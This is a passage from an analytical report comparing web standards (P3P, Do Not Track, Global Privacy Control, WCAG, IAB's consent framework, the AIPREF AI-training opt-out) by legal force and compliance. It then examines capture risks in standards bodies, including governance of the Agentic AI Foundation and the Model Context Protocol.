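In British and Australian banking, the technical standard and the legal duty arrived at about the same time, so their effects are hard to separate. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes many of the web's standards, offers better comparisons because it has worked on several standards meant to protect users, some backed by law and some not. Two of these, the Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control signals, send websites almost the same message.

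### P3P: privacy policies that a browser can read

In 2002 W3C published P3P (Platform for Privacy Preferences), a format for website privacy policies that let browsers compare them with users' preferences. Along with the full policy, which was a detailed file, a site could provide a compact policy that used short codes to summarise what it did with cookies, the small files that let a site recognise a returning browser. The code TEL, for example, meant telemarketing.

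Internet Explorer gave sites a reason to publish compact policies. At its default setting, it rejected cookies from third parties, such as advertising companies, that didn't have one. But it checked policies only for combinations of codes that indicated objectionable practices. It ignored codes it didn't recognise and didn't check whether required ones were missing. Amazon's policy consisted of a single invented code, "AMZN", and Internet Explorer accepted it.

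*Token Attempt* (Leon, Cranor and colleagues, 2010), a Carnegie Mellon University study, examined compact policies from 33,139 websites and found errors in 11,176 of them (34%). About 98% of the faulty policies got past Internet Explorer's default filter. The researchers searched automatically for invalid, missing or contradictory codes, so the count excludes policies that were correctly written but false. Six domains that hosted many sites produced nearly 40% of the faulty policies, and the error rate falls to 24% if each domain counts once. Some errors were probably typing mistakes, but others were deliberate. One invalid policy appeared 2,756 times and came from Microsoft's own support site, which recommended it as a workaround for blocked cookies. Errors were just as common among sites with a privacy seal from the company TRUSTe, appearing in 134 of the 391 that also had a compact policy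 (34%).

P3P had some legal force in principle. In 2002 regulators from several countries agreed that consumers could rely on a P3P policy as a statement by the company, and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive statements. That January, someone proposed getting past the filter with a normal policy plus an extra code that in effect meant "just kidding". Cranor (2002) replied that this would violate the specification and that many people expected the FTC to consider it deceptive. But by the 2010 study, the FTC had brought no cases over machine-readable policies. An advertising company's cookies were blocked if it declared no policy, but it could declare a meaningless one without penalty. W3C retired P3P as obsolete in 2018.

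### Do Not Track and the fight over defaults

With Do Not Track, the user's browser adds the line "DNT: 1" to each request to tell the website that the user prefers not to be tracked. Hoyt (2020), in *The sad, slow-motion death of Do Not Track*, recounts that the first prototype took a few minutes to write in 2009 and that the major browsers added the setting between January 2011 and November 2012. It was much harder to agree on what a website should do when it received the signal, and W3C set up a working group to settle this in September 2011.

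The Digital Advertising Alliance, which represented more than 5,000 companies, at first seemed willing to cooperate. According to eWeek's *Microsoft Sets Do Not Track as Default in Internet Explorer 10*, the alliance said its members had agreed at a White House event in February 2012 to honour the signal as long as it was not a default setting. In May, Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer 10 would send it by default. The Digital Advertising Alliance's *DAA Statement on DNT Browser Settings* responded that members did not have to honour such signals, because they represented "browser-manufacturer choice" rather than the user's choice. Roy Fielding, an editor of W3C's specification, changed the Apache web server software to discard the signal when it came from Internet Explorer 10.

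The advertisers had a reasonable point about defaults. The final specification, *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* (Fielding and Singer, 2019), required browsers to leave the setting off until the user chose otherwise, on the grounds that recipients would respect the signal only if they believed it was deliberate. But most people never change their privacy settings, so a default of "no signal" also decides for them. The advertisers' promise cost them little while few people used the signal, but Internet Explorer's default would have made it expensive. The alliance also had a competing system to protect, its own opt-out website, which about a million people had used to make a choice.

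Most websites went on ignoring Do Not Track after Microsoft dropped its default in April 2015, so the dispute over defaults can't fully explain why they ignored it. Twitter, which had honoured the signal, stopped in 2017. The advertising alliance had left the W3C group in 2013, although W3C promised to continue "with renewed momentum", as Consumer Watchdog's *Web Standards Group Plans To Continue Do-Not-Track Effort* recorded. The specification didn't require recipients to act on a user's preference, and left that to separate documents. From 2014, California required websites to disclose how they responded to Do Not Track, but a site could comply by stating that it ignored the signal.

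W3C closed its Do Not Track working group on 17 January 2019 because, in the words of Jia (2019), "adoption has not proceeded". Websites and advertising companies had not adopted the signal, though browsers and many users had. W3C's *Do Not Track and the GDPR* (2018) notes that all the major browsers could send it, and the privacy company DuckDuckGo found in 2018 that about 23% of US adults had switched it on. But most browser makers had not built the part of the specification that would have let a site ask a user for an exception.

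In 2023 a Berlin court barred LinkedIn from telling users that it ignored Do Not Track signals, because such a signal could be a valid objection under EU data protection law. By then Apple had removed Do Not Track from Safari. The technology had not changed since W3C abandoned it, but the court found that it could trigger a legal duty.

### Global Privacy Control

Global Privacy Control (GPC) is technically very similar. A browser or extension adds a line to each request to show that the user does not want the site to sell or share their data. A coalition of companies, publishers and researchers introduced it in 2020, and W3C later took up the specification. The main difference is that the California Consumer Privacy Act gives people a right to opt out of such sales, and businesses covered by the act must treat the signal as an opt-out request.

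In August 2022 the California Attorney General announced a $1.2 million settlement with the cosmetics retailer Sephora. Sephora had let other companies collect data about its online customers in return for services, which the state considered a sale. Sephora had not told customers about this or acted on opt-outs sent through GPC. The state also sent notices to other businesses that it believed were ignoring the signal. Because Sephora settled, no court ruled on the state's interpretation, but other companies could see what ignoring GPC might cost. The Record's *Big tech fails to opt out users requesting not to be tracked* reports that Disney paid $2.75 million in February 2026.

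Compliance is still far from complete. *Usability and Enforceability of Global Privacy Control* tested 464 sites that stored the user's opt-out status in a standard format, and found that only 54 (12%) changed it to "opted out" after receiving a GPC signal. Hausladen, Wang and colleagues later examined 11,708 sites, using four such records, in *Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time*. The security company Reflectiz, in its account of that study, *Over Half of Websites Don’t Respect User Privacy*, reports that 45% of websites complied in April 2024. The two samples differ, so the figures don't prove that compliance nearly quadrupled. The records also show only that a site registered the opt-out, and it could still sell the data.

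In April 2026 the auditing firm webXray, run by a former Google privacy engineer, reported that Google ignored the signal 86% of the time. Its test did not measure the same behaviour as the academic studies. California's privacy agency did not comment on the finding, according to The Markup's *Websites break California privacy law at industrial scale survey finds* (2026). webXray estimated that penalties for all the sites it found in violation could reach billions of dollars.

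Until now, the law has required websites to honour the signal but has not required browsers to offer it. From 1 January 2027, a new law, AB 566, will require every desktop and mobile browser to include a setting that sends an opt-out signal, according to BCLP's *How the California Opt Me Out Act Will Impact the AdTech Ecosystem* (2025). The setting must be easy for "a reasonable person to locate and configure", as quoted in Orrick's *California enacts browser opt-out signal legislation* (2025). Users still have to turn it on, so the law avoids the argument that ended cooperation over Internet Explorer 10. The law also protects browser makers from liability if a website ignores the signal, according to IAPP's *California governor signs new law requiring in-browser opt-out preference signal*.

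Since January 2026, websites have also had to confirm to users that they have honoured a GPC opt-out. In *GPC Opt Out*, Grigsby (2026) found that many consent banners do this so confusingly that the confusion might be deliberate. Still, the rule gives users something to check, which Do Not Track mostly did not.

### The accessibility guidelines

W3C's Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) explain how to make websites usable for people with disabilities. For example, an image needs a text description that software can read aloud to a blind user. The guidelines set three levels of conformance (A, AA and AAA), and most laws use AA.

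Software can test some of the requirements exactly. To check whether people with poor eyesight can read a text, it compares the brightness of the text and the background:

contrast ratio = (*L*₁ + 0.05) / (*L*₂ + 0.05)

Here *L*₁ is the relative luminance of the lighter colour and *L*₂ that of the darker, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. Black text on white has a ratio of 1.05/0.05, or 21 to 1. Level AA requires at least 4.5 to 1 for ordinary text. Other requirements need human judgement. For example, software can detect that an image has a description but can't reliably determine whether the description serves its purpose.

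WCAG first appeared in 1999, and governments gradually made versions of it mandatory:

| Rule | Who must comply | Technical standard | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Section 508 standards | Federal agencies | WCAG 2.0, level AA | Since January 2018 |
| US rule under Title II of the Americans with Disabilities Act | State and local governments | WCAG 2.1, level AA | 26 April 2027 for populations of 50,000 or more; 26 April 2028 for smaller ones and special districts |
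| EU Web Accessibility Directive | Public bodies | European standard EN 301 549, which includes WCAG 2.1 AA | Websites since September 2020, mobile apps since June 2021 |
| European Accessibility Act | Online shops, banks and some other businesses | The act's own requirements; companies commonly use EN 301 549 | Since 28 June 2025, with some transitional exceptions until 2030 |

In April 2026, days before the first deadline, the Department of Justice postponed the dates for US state and local governments by a year. Private US businesses are not subject to an equivalent technical rule, but thousands of them face accessibility lawsuits each year, and settlements often require them to follow WCAG.

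Most websites still don't conform to WCAG. The accessibility organisation WebAIM tests the home pages of the million most popular websites every year. In 2025 it detected WCAG failures on 94.8% of them, only slightly fewer than the 97.8% in 2019. The most common problem, text with too little contrast, appeared on 79% of pages. The true failure rate is higher, because WebAIM's automated tests miss some failures. But these figures don't measure compliance with the law, since many of the sites aren't legally required to follow WCAG.

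US federal agencies are a better test. The General Services Administration reported in 2023 that less than 30% of the government's most-viewed web pages, documents and other technology fully conformed to the Section 508 standards, more than five years after the current version took effect. A single unlabelled button is enough to fail a page, so many failing pages may still be usable. Still, the result shows that most pages can remain out of compliance despite a clear legal duty and a testable standard if agencies face few consequences.

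Companies have also made false claims about compliance with WCAG, as some websites did with P3P. In 2025 the FTC required the software company accessiBe to pay $1 million over claims that its automated tool could make any website comply with WCAG. This time the regulator did act, though against the company that sold the tool and not the websites that used it.

### The advertising industry's definition of consent

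Advertisers rejected Do Not Track, but EU law still required many of them to get consent. IAB Europe, a trade association for digital advertising, published the Transparency and Consent Framework (TCF) in April 2018, a month before the General Data Protection Regulation took effect. Baycloud's *The IABEU's Consent & Transparency Framework fails to meet increasing demand* criticises the industry for refusing to respect Do Not Track and calls the framework an inadequate substitute. Baycloud took part in the W3C group and sells consent software, so it had an interest in the alternative to the framework.

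Under the framework, a news site shows each visitor a pop-up that lists the companies that want to use the visitor's data and their purposes, such as personalised advertising. Software encodes the visitor's choices in a line of characters called the TC String. The site passes this string to the companies that bid to show the visitor an advertisement, which read it to find out what they may do. Thousands of websites could use the same format, much as shops can accept the same kind of mandate under an agent payment protocol.

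In February 2022 the Belgian Data Protection Authority, acting with other European regulators, ruled that the framework violated data protection law. It found that the pop-ups described purposes too vaguely for users to understand what they were agreeing to. It also held that the TC String was personal data and that IAB Europe was a joint controller, meaning it shared legal responsibility for the processing. The authority fined IAB Europe €250,000 and ordered it to make the framework comply with the law.

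IAB Europe argued that it had only written a standard and did not handle anyone's data. The Market Court, a Brussels appeal court, referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which ruled on 7 March 2024 that a TC String is personal data if someone can reasonably link it to an identifier such as an IP address. The Court of Justice also held that IAB Europe was a joint controller, even without direct access to the data, because it influenced the processing for its own purposes and helped determine how it was done. Its members had to follow its technical rules, and it could suspend those that didn't. But the court said this responsibility did not automatically extend to everything websites and advertisers later did with the data.

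On 14 May 2025 the Market Court annulled the Belgian decision because of procedural flaws but reached many of the same conclusions. It confirmed that the TC String was personal data and that IAB Europe was jointly responsible for the creation and use of the strings, and it upheld the €250,000 fine. It did not hold IAB Europe responsible for the advertising auctions that followed. The framework remained in use after the ruling.

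The case had already affected the specification. In May 2023, while the appeal was pending, IAB Europe published version 2.2, which no longer lets companies rely on their own "legitimate interest" instead of the user's consent for personalised advertising. This addressed one of the authority's objections, though other regulators had also pressed for the change.

The rulings matter for any consortium that defines how companies record consent. The Agentic AI Foundation probably faces less legal risk than IAB Europe did, because anyone can use MCP without joining the foundation or accepting its rules, and the foundation can't suspend a shop's server. An organisation that registers agents, sets binding rules for them and removes those that disobey, as Visa does for payments, looks more like IAB Europe. A consortium that enforces its rules more strongly may therefore take on more legal responsibility.

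### How much of the difference the law explains

| Standard | Legal force | Measured result |
|---|---|---|
| P3P | False declarations might be deceptive, but the FTC had brought no case by 2010 | Errors in 34% of compact policies |
| Do Not Track | No US duty to honour it | Most sites ignored it |
| Global Privacy Control | Binding on many businesses in California, with penalties | 45% of tested sites complied in April 2024 |
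| WCAG | Binding on public bodies and some businesses | Less than 30% of leading US federal pages and documents fully conformed in 2023 |
| TCF | Voluntary, but data protection law applies to its users and its author | Wide use, with changes to its terms during the litigation |

The percentages measure different things, so they aren't a basis for ranking the standards. The most useful comparison is between Do Not Track and GPC, because the signals are so alike. Almost all recipients refused to honor Do Not Track, while almost half of the tested sites complied with GPC. This is strong evidence that legal force matters when a signal costs its recipients money.

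California law supplied definitions as well as a penalty. The Do Not Track group spent years disputing what "tracking" meant and which uses of data a site could continue. With GPC, the legislature had already defined the sale and sharing of data, and many businesses had built an opt-out process for customers who clicked a link. They could connect the new signal to that process. A legal duty to honour Do Not Track in 2012 would have worked less well, because regulators would first have had to settle what the duty required.

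Enforcement matters as much as the legal duty to comply. Publishing a false P3P policy was safe in practice, despite the theoretical risk. Only 12% of sites in the earlier study honoured GPC, even though it already had legal force. Researchers and regulators can find GPC violations without the company's help by sending the signal and watching what the site does.

The standards also threatened different interests. Signals that opt users out of tracking directly reduce advertising revenue, so advertisers have a reason to resist them even when they are easy to implement. Accessibility mostly takes time and attention, and a website may gain customers from it. That may be why WCAG met less organised opposition, though its many small requirements still require a lot of work on every page. Legal force is probably necessary for privacy signals, but better tools and regular testing may do as much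 for accessibility as another mandate.

If an agent told a shop that its user refused to share their data, that would be a signal of the first kind, because the shop could profit from ignoring it.

### AIPREF and the training opt-out

The IETF's AI Preferences group (AIPREF) is preparing a signal, similar to Do Not Track, that publishers could put in robots.txt, the file that lists which parts of a site automated visitors should avoid. Under the August 2026 draft of *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), a publisher that wanted to appear in search results but not in training data could write "train-ai=n, search=y". If two statements conflict, the more restrictive one applies. If the publisher writes nothing, its preference is "unknown", and the draft lets each company decide what to do.

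The IETF chartered the group in January 2025 and expected specifications by that September. But when the group asked for final comments, participants raised fundamental objections. Some pointed out that AI is a technique, not a purpose, according to IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025). Search engines already use AI throughout their systems, so a publisher that refused all "AI use" might unintentionally disappear from search results. The group began to define purposes instead, and IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* shows a new deadline of August 2026.

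It missed that date as well. The August draft defined only training and search, and stated that its contents did not reflect consensus. A September version has three categories, according to *「検索はOK、学習はNG」をrobots.txtに書く草案* (日高, 2026). *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026) reports that by November the group had mostly settled its definitions of training and search but was still arguing over uses after training, such as a model consulting a web page to answer a question. Many AI agents use the web this way, so the unresolved category is the most important one for them.

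On 30 October 2026, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced support for a simpler signal without waiting for the group. Kelley's *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal* proposes a word for AI training that a publisher would put in robots.txt where a crawler's name normally goes. One entry would then cover every participating company's crawlers, including ones the publisher has never heard of. Kelley works at Anthropic and submitted the draft as an individual, so it has no formal standing in the IETF. Cooper argues that it could still become a de facto standard because of the companies behind it.

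Companies will not all apply the same entry in the same way. Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, reports that Google will also apply it to grounding, in which its Gemini models consult web content as they answer, so publishers can't use this signal to refuse training but still appear in Gemini's answers. From 1 March 2027, Microsoft will stop treating two older settings as an AI opt-out, and publishers that rely on them must switch or lose their protection. OpenAI, in *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*, calls its commitment voluntary and promises to implement the signal "in the coming months". Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary*, points out that publishers still depend on each company to keep its word.

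AIPREF has some legal support that Do Not Track lacked. EU copyright law generally lets companies mine publicly available content unless the rights holder has opted out, and machine-readable opt-outs count for online content. The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting these opt-outs. Companies that sign the act's code of practice also commit to following machine-readable preferences, and Cooper identifies this commitment as part of the reason for AIPREF. *グーグル、AI学習拒否の共通シグナルをrobots.txtに2027年導入へ IETFで標準化議論* (久遠, 2026) reports that Google describes the new signal as consistent with the code and with regulators' requests. The four companies may therefore be preparing for legal duties as well as responding to publishers.

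Even with that support, violations will be harder to detect than under GPC. A publisher can see in its server logs that a crawler copied a page, but not whether the company later trained a model on it, and the same crawler may collect pages for search. The summaries of training data that the AI Act requires don't list every page. To check, a regulator would have to inspect the company's records, which neither AIPREF nor Kelley's draft requires the company to keep.

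## Who makes the decisions, and how capture happens

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced their AI training signal without waiting for the IETF's group, in which no company has a reserved seat. The same companies hold four of the nine seats on the AAIF's governing board. Those seats make it easier for them to agree on common protocols but increase the risk of capture, in which the parties whose conduct the rules affect control rule-making and use it for their own benefit.

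### Five routes to capture

The most visible way to capture a consortium is to buy a vote. Many consortia include voting rights in their more expensive memberships, so small companies may have little say and consumers usually have none. US merchants complained of a similar lack of influence over EMVCo, which the card networks own.

Control of the text and the code can matter more than votes. An editor decides how to word a compromise, and whoever maintains the reference code sets the defaults that most developers inherit.

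Companies can also capture a standards process by hiring staff that others can't afford, a route familiar from the dispute over OAuth 2.0. Mueller and Yoo (2025) point out in *Taking Standards Seriously* that large companies often employ specialists who work only on standards. They can respond to every proposal and submit many of their own.

Patents can also give a company control. In a "patent ambush", a company helps to write a standard that depends on its patent and reveals the patent only after others have built products. In 1992 Dell's representative told a computer graphics standards group that Dell had no patent on the group's new design. Manufacturers put the design into more than 1.4 million computers within eight months, and Dell then claimed a patent on it. In 1996 the US Federal Trade Commission barred Dell from enforcing the patent. The Model Context Protocol is partly protected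 against this because it requires contributors of code and specification text to use the Apache 2.0 licence, under which they also license any patents that their contributions need. The requirement does not cover patents held by companies that have never contributed.

Finally, companies can choose a favourable venue. If one body's members want strict rules, a company can take its proposal to another body or start a new one. The advertising industry did something similar when it left W3C's Do Not Track group and kept its own opt-out system.

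### Hydrolevel and Allied Tube

Two US Supreme Court cases show capture in detail. The first concerned the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), whose boiler safety code was law in 46 states. The code required a device that cuts off a boiler's fuel when its water runs low. In 1971 Hydrolevel, a small manufacturer whose device included a time delay, won an important customer from the market leader, McDonnell & Miller.

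A vice-president of McDonnell & Miller was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and his colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman and planned a letter asking ASME whether a device with a time delay complied. ASME forwarded the letter to the chairman, who drafted the reply, and a member of ASME's staff sent it on the society's letterhead. The reply suggested that such devices were unsafe, and McDonnell & Miller's sales staff used it to discourage customers from buying Hydrolevel's product.

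The Supreme Court ruled in 1982 that ASME was liable under antitrust law, even though it had neither approved the scheme nor profited from it. The volunteers had appeared to speak for ASME, and the court reasoned that liability would encourage it to prevent such abuse.

The second case, *Allied Tube v. Indian Head*, concerned the National Electrical Code, which many state and local governments adopt as law. The code allowed steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires. In 1980 an expert panel of the National Fire Protection Association, which writes the code, approved a proposal to allow plastic conduit as well. The proposal then went to a vote at the association's annual meeting.

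Steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against plastic, and spent more than $100,000 on their registration and attendance. Allied Tube, the largest US maker of steel conduit, recruited 155 of them. Group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits when and how to vote. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390, so it would almost certainly have passed without the recruits.

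The steel companies had followed the association's rules. Allied Tube argued that influencing a code that governments adopt was a form of lobbying, which US antitrust law protects. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1988 and upheld a $3.8 million verdict for the plastic-conduit manufacturer, an amount that antitrust law automatically triples.

Antitrust law helped in both cases because a competitor had lost sales. It offers less protection when a standard serves all the companies in a market at the expense of their users. If every agent company preferred fewer confirmation prompts, a customer whose agent cancelled the wrong order would have no comparable claim.

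### Encrypted media at W3C

In 2017 W3C had to decide whether to approve Encrypted Media Extensions, a standard way for websites to play copy-protected video. A website passes the encrypted video to a decryption module in the browser, and the module enforces the video company's restrictions. The specification covers the connection to the module but not the module itself. The specification's editors worked for Google, Microsoft and Netflix.

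The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, led the opposition. US law can penalise people for breaking copy protection even for a lawful purpose, such as looking for security flaws or adapting a video for blind viewers. Opponents also feared that a new browser would need permission from the few companies that made decryption modules. As a compromise, the EFF proposed that W3C members promise not to use these laws against people who broke the protection for otherwise lawful reasons.

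Supporters, including W3C's director, Tim Berners-Lee, replied that video companies would use copy protection whatever W3C did. Without a web standard, the companies would rely on plug-ins or separate apps, which gave users less privacy and security, whereas a browser could isolate a decryption module from the rest of the computer. W3C did not require the promise the EFF had asked for, because its members couldn't agree on one.

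Berners-Lee approved the specification in July 2017, and the EFF organised the first appeal in W3C's history. In the resulting vote, 108 members supported the specification, 57 opposed it and 20 abstained. W3C, which normally tries to work by consensus, published the standard that September with the support of 58% of those voting. The EFF resigned the same day.

The case for capture is fairly weak for the specification itself, because major browsers already supported the technology and both sides had argued in public. It is stronger for the rejected promise, which would not have changed how any browser played a video but would have made some of the members deciding whether to require it give up a legal right. Still, their refusal doesn't prove capture, because companies could reasonably have feared that the promise would also protect people who copied films illegally.

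### How to distinguish capture from expertise

People who build a technology usually know the most about it, so their influence on a standard is not in itself suspicious. W3C's vote lacked the evidence of abuse found in Hydrolevel and Allied Tube. In Hydrolevel, people with a hidden interest had helped write both the question and the answer. In Allied Tube, the deciding votes came from people recruited for their loyalty, after an expert panel had reached the opposite conclusion.

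Most cases will be less clear. A company may sincerely believe that a rule that saves it money is also technically better. MCP's maintainers, for example, chose SHOULD for confirmation prompts, which suits companies that sell unattended agents. But an expert with no financial interest could have made the same choice because frequent prompts cause approval fatigue.

A pattern across many decisions would be better evidence. Suppose MCP's maintainers accepted 60% of proposals from employees of platinum members and 20% of those from everyone else. The difference could be due to favouritism, or to the employees having more time to prepare. Researchers could ask independent engineers to grade the proposals without knowing who wrote them, then compare proposals with the same grade. If outsiders' proposals still failed more often, especially those that would cost platinum members money, this would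 be strong evidence of capture. Proposals to change MCP are public, so researchers could do this study now.

### How the AAIF allocates seats

The AAIF's tiers differ in price and, more importantly, in voting power. Agentic AI Foundation lists these annual fees for organisations that already belong to the Linux Foundation:

| Tier | Annual fee | Governing board | Technical committee |
|---|---|---|---|
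| Platinum | $350,000, with no places available | One seat for each of eight members | One seat for each member |
| Gold | $200,000 | One seat for all members together | None |
| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, depending on size | None | None |
| Associate (nonprofits, universities and public bodies) | Free | None | None |

The charter limits platinum membership to eight, and the original eight companies still hold every place. Even a company as large as Visa therefore can't buy a guaranteed seat. As a gold member, Visa pays more than half the platinum fee to help elect one representative. Stanford University and the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, joined as associates in August 2026, according to the Linux Foundation, so they have no vote.

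For the foundation's first three years, platinum members that have contributed projects can also veto changes to the charter, new policies, additional projects and any increase in the limit of eight. Bucknall and colleagues name Anthropic, Block and OpenAI as the members with this veto. The foundation has still accepted new projects. EconoTimes' *Agentic AI Foundation Adds Four Projects to Reach 10 Hosted Initiatives* (2026) reported in October that it hosted ten, up from three at its launch. But the veto could stop a reform that would weaken the founders' position.

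The AAIF describes its governance as inclusive. *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (Nalley, 2026) presents the gold members' seat, which went to a Shopify executive, as a commitment to "community-driven governance". Nalley works for Amazon Web Services and chairs the AAIF's board. The foundation has also opened its working groups to members at every level, and anyone can watch the technical committee's meetings. These measures help outsiders learn about a decision and argue against it, but they don't give outsiders a vote.

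### Who decides what MCP requires

When Anthropic donated MCP, Model Context Protocol (2025) explained that the AAIF's board would decide on budgets, members and new projects, while each project kept "full autonomy" over its technical direction. A platinum seat therefore doesn't include a vote on whether MCP should require confirmation prompts. This is a safeguard against the sale of technical decisions, but it also means that adding board seats would not by itself give users more influence over the specification.

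Two lead maintainers and six core maintainers make the final decisions on MCP. The core maintainers meet every two weeks to vote on proposals. The lead maintainers can veto any decision, and they appoint and remove core maintainers. Model Context Protocol states that a lead maintainer's role is "held for life". Contributors can't vote a lead maintainer out. If one leaves, any remaining lead maintainers choose the successor.

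Only lead maintainers can propose changes to these rules. Bucknall and colleagues conclude that any decision to make MCP's leadership more accountable depends on two people. This is slightly too strong, because two-thirds of the core maintainers and LF Projects, the Linux Foundation company that legally holds the project, must also approve a change. But they can only block changes that the lead maintainers propose, and the core maintainers owe their positions to the lead maintainers.

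MCP's rules assign each role to a person rather than an employer, partly to prevent what Model Context Protocol's original proposal calls "capture by any single organization". A core maintainer who changes jobs keeps the role, and Anthropic can't simply appoint a replacement. But all eight leaders work for platinum members of the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), and several also have roles in the foundation. One lead maintainer chairs its technical committee and a core maintainer is co-chair, positions the foundation lists under Anthropic and Microsoft. OpenAI's Nick Cooper is both a core maintainer of MCP and a member of the foundation's board, according to its *Governing Board*.

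The Model Context Protocol has taken some steps to share power more widely. In April 2026, it announced a second lead maintainer and a new core maintainer from Amazon Web Services, and said its governance model was meant to stop any one person from becoming a bottleneck (Model Context Protocol, 2026). When a dispute within a working group reaches the core maintainers, the one who resolves it must not share an employer or other affiliation with either side. This rule helps with conflicts of interest, but it doesn't cover an ordinary vote on a proposal that would help a core maintainer's employer.

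Bucknall and colleagues found that these arrangements make abuse possible, but they explicitly do not claim that any has occurred. Lead maintainers could favour their employer's models, block a feature that would help a competitor, or refuse a security measure their employer dislikes. Anthropic's refusal to change how MCP's SDKs launch local servers shows how much such a decision can matter, though Anthropic had a conventional technical reason for it.

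### Other Linux Foundation bodies

When the AAIF launched, the Linux Foundation told The Stack, a technology news site, that it would have a similar structure to several of its other foundations. Two of these were the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts widely used software for running cloud services, and the PyTorch Foundation, which hosts a tool for building AI models. The charters show important differences:

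| | AAIF | CNCF | PyTorch Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board seats for platinum members | One each, with a limit of eight members | One each | One each |
| Board seats for gold members | One in total | One for every five members, up to three | One for every three members |
| Board seats for silver members | None | One for every ten members, up to three | One for every ten members, up to three |
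| Other board seats | None | Two elected developers and the chairs of two committees | One associate member and one technical representative |
| Can others remove a project's leaders? | Not MCP's lead maintainers | Kubernetes contributors elect its leaders every two years | A large majority of core maintainers can remove PyTorch's lead maintainer |

The CNCF also reserves a separate advisory body for organisations that use its software but don't sell it. An AAIF equivalent could represent shops and banks that depend on agent protocols. The CNCF's charter lists neutrality as a value and rejects "pay-to-play" decisions, while the AAIF's charter has no section on values. Members can cite a written commitment to neutrality when they object, though it doesn't guarantee neutral conduct.

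At least one other Linux Foundation fund limits its highest membership tier, as the AAIF does. The Linux Foundation's *The x402 Foundation Directed Fund Participation Agreement*, which sets the rules for a foundation that supports a payment protocol, limits that tier to 20 members and gives all general members a single board seat between them. However, the x402 board can raise the limit by an ordinary vote, and no founding company has a veto. Bucknall and colleagues describe the limit on platinum members as absent from other Linux Foundation funds, which is true of the two they compared but not of x402. The AAIF stands out mainly because it combines a low limit, a veto for some founders, and a leading project whose heads serve for life.

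### The IETF's random committee

A nominating committee selects people for the IETF's main leadership bodies, mostly for two-year terms, and another body confirms the choices. Each year the IETF draws the committee's ten members at random from experienced participants who have volunteered. Attending three of the previous five meetings is one way to qualify. No more than two of the ten can have the same main employer, so a company can't take over the committee by persuading hundreds of employees to volunteer.

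IETF participants can also remove a leader. If 20 eligible people sign a petition, the IETF forms a recall committee, chosen in much the same random way, which can remove the leader by a three-quarters vote of its members. MCP's contributors have neither of these powers.

But a random draw can only be as representative as the people who volunteer. Companies pay many participants to work on IETF standards full-time, and some critics consider this a form of corporate capture. Bucknall and colleagues cite an analysis that found the most influential 10% of contributors wrote 32% to 42% of draft specifications between 2010 and 2019. Some concentration is normal in volunteer work, so this figure alone doesn't show that the process is unfair. Critics also say that a confrontational style of discussion discourages nonprofit groups, and changing the voting rules wouldn't fix that.

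The IETF's method therefore makes leaders more accountable to other engineers than to the public. Adopting it would still improve MCP's governance. A randomly selected committee would probably include people whose employers had no seat on the AAIF's board, and lead maintainers would know that others could replace them.

### Arguments for concentrated control

Defenders of the present arrangement can point to its speed. In January 2026, about seven weeks after the AAIF's launch, MCP gained its first official extension, which lets tools show interactive pages inside a conversation. OpenAI and Anthropic developed it together and adopted it in ChatGPT and Claude. Nalley credits the AAIF's neutral structure for this cooperation, although the work built on software that predated the foundation. The IETF's AI Preferences group, by contrast, missed two deadlines. But fast decisions don't require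 leaders who serve for life. PyTorch also gives its lead maintainer the final say, and its rule for removing that person doesn't slow decisions unless someone uses it.

Coherent design is probably the best argument for a few strong leaders. OAuth 2.0's working group left disputed choices to each developer, whereas a lead maintainer can pick one option and reject the rest. Coherence matters most while a protocol is changing quickly, so this argument supports giving leaders temporary powers. The founders' veto over the AAIF's charter expires after three years, but the lead maintainers' powers over MCP have no end date.

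Expertise is scarce, and Mueller and Yoo doubt that governments can match the private sector, where new AI PhDs can earn up to $800,000 a year. That scarcity is a good reason to let engineers from AI companies write the rules on tokens and message formats, but a weaker reason to let them decide alone how much risk customers should bear in return for fewer prompts, because that choice also depends on what customers value.

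Anyone who dislikes MCP's leadership can legally copy its code and start a competing version, known as a fork. But a fork would begin without MCP's servers and users, and many companies that could support it already back MCP through the AAIF. A fork is realistic only if a very large platform leads it. A small shop or a consumer group couldn't do that, but OpenAI or Google probably could, which gives Anthropic's maintainers a reason to treat those two companies fairly.

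Competition among the AAIF's members also offers some protection against capture. Mueller and Yoo argue that AI companies have different interests and can stop one another from dominating a standards body. The AAIF's platinum members include model developers, cloud providers and a payments company, so they would probably resist a rule that plainly favoured Anthropic. They are less likely to resist a rule that benefits all of them, such as one that leaves security to application developers.

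### Mueller and Yoo's case for private standards

Mueller and Yoo accept that private standards have serious weaknesses, but defend them as the "second-best" way to govern AI, meaning the best practicable one. They argue that critics should compare private standards with real governments, not with a perfect regulator. European legislators, for instance, spent more than a year designing the AI Act around single-purpose systems, then had to revise it after ChatGPT appeared.

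Governments are also open to capture. Mueller and Yoo cite a finding that industry groups had 170 times as many informal contacts with the US Environmental Protection Agency as public-interest groups did. But a US agency generally has to publish proposed rules, consider comments and give reasons that a court can review. MCP's maintainers also publish proposals and accept comments, but nobody outside the project can overturn an unreasonable decision unless it breaks the law.

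Mueller and Yoo also expect that if companies moved to a more lenient standards body, public backlash and the threat of regulation would deter most companies from adopting weak standards. Neither deterrent persuaded most websites to honour the Do Not Track signal, which casts doubt on this prediction.

Mueller and Yoo's defense of standards also depends on an open process in which companies, researchers and civil society all have real influence. The AAIF admits civil society groups as associates but gives them no vote, so the article doesn't justify the AAIF's current structure. It is closer to a list of reforms, including clear rules on conflicts of interest and support for groups that can't afford to take part.

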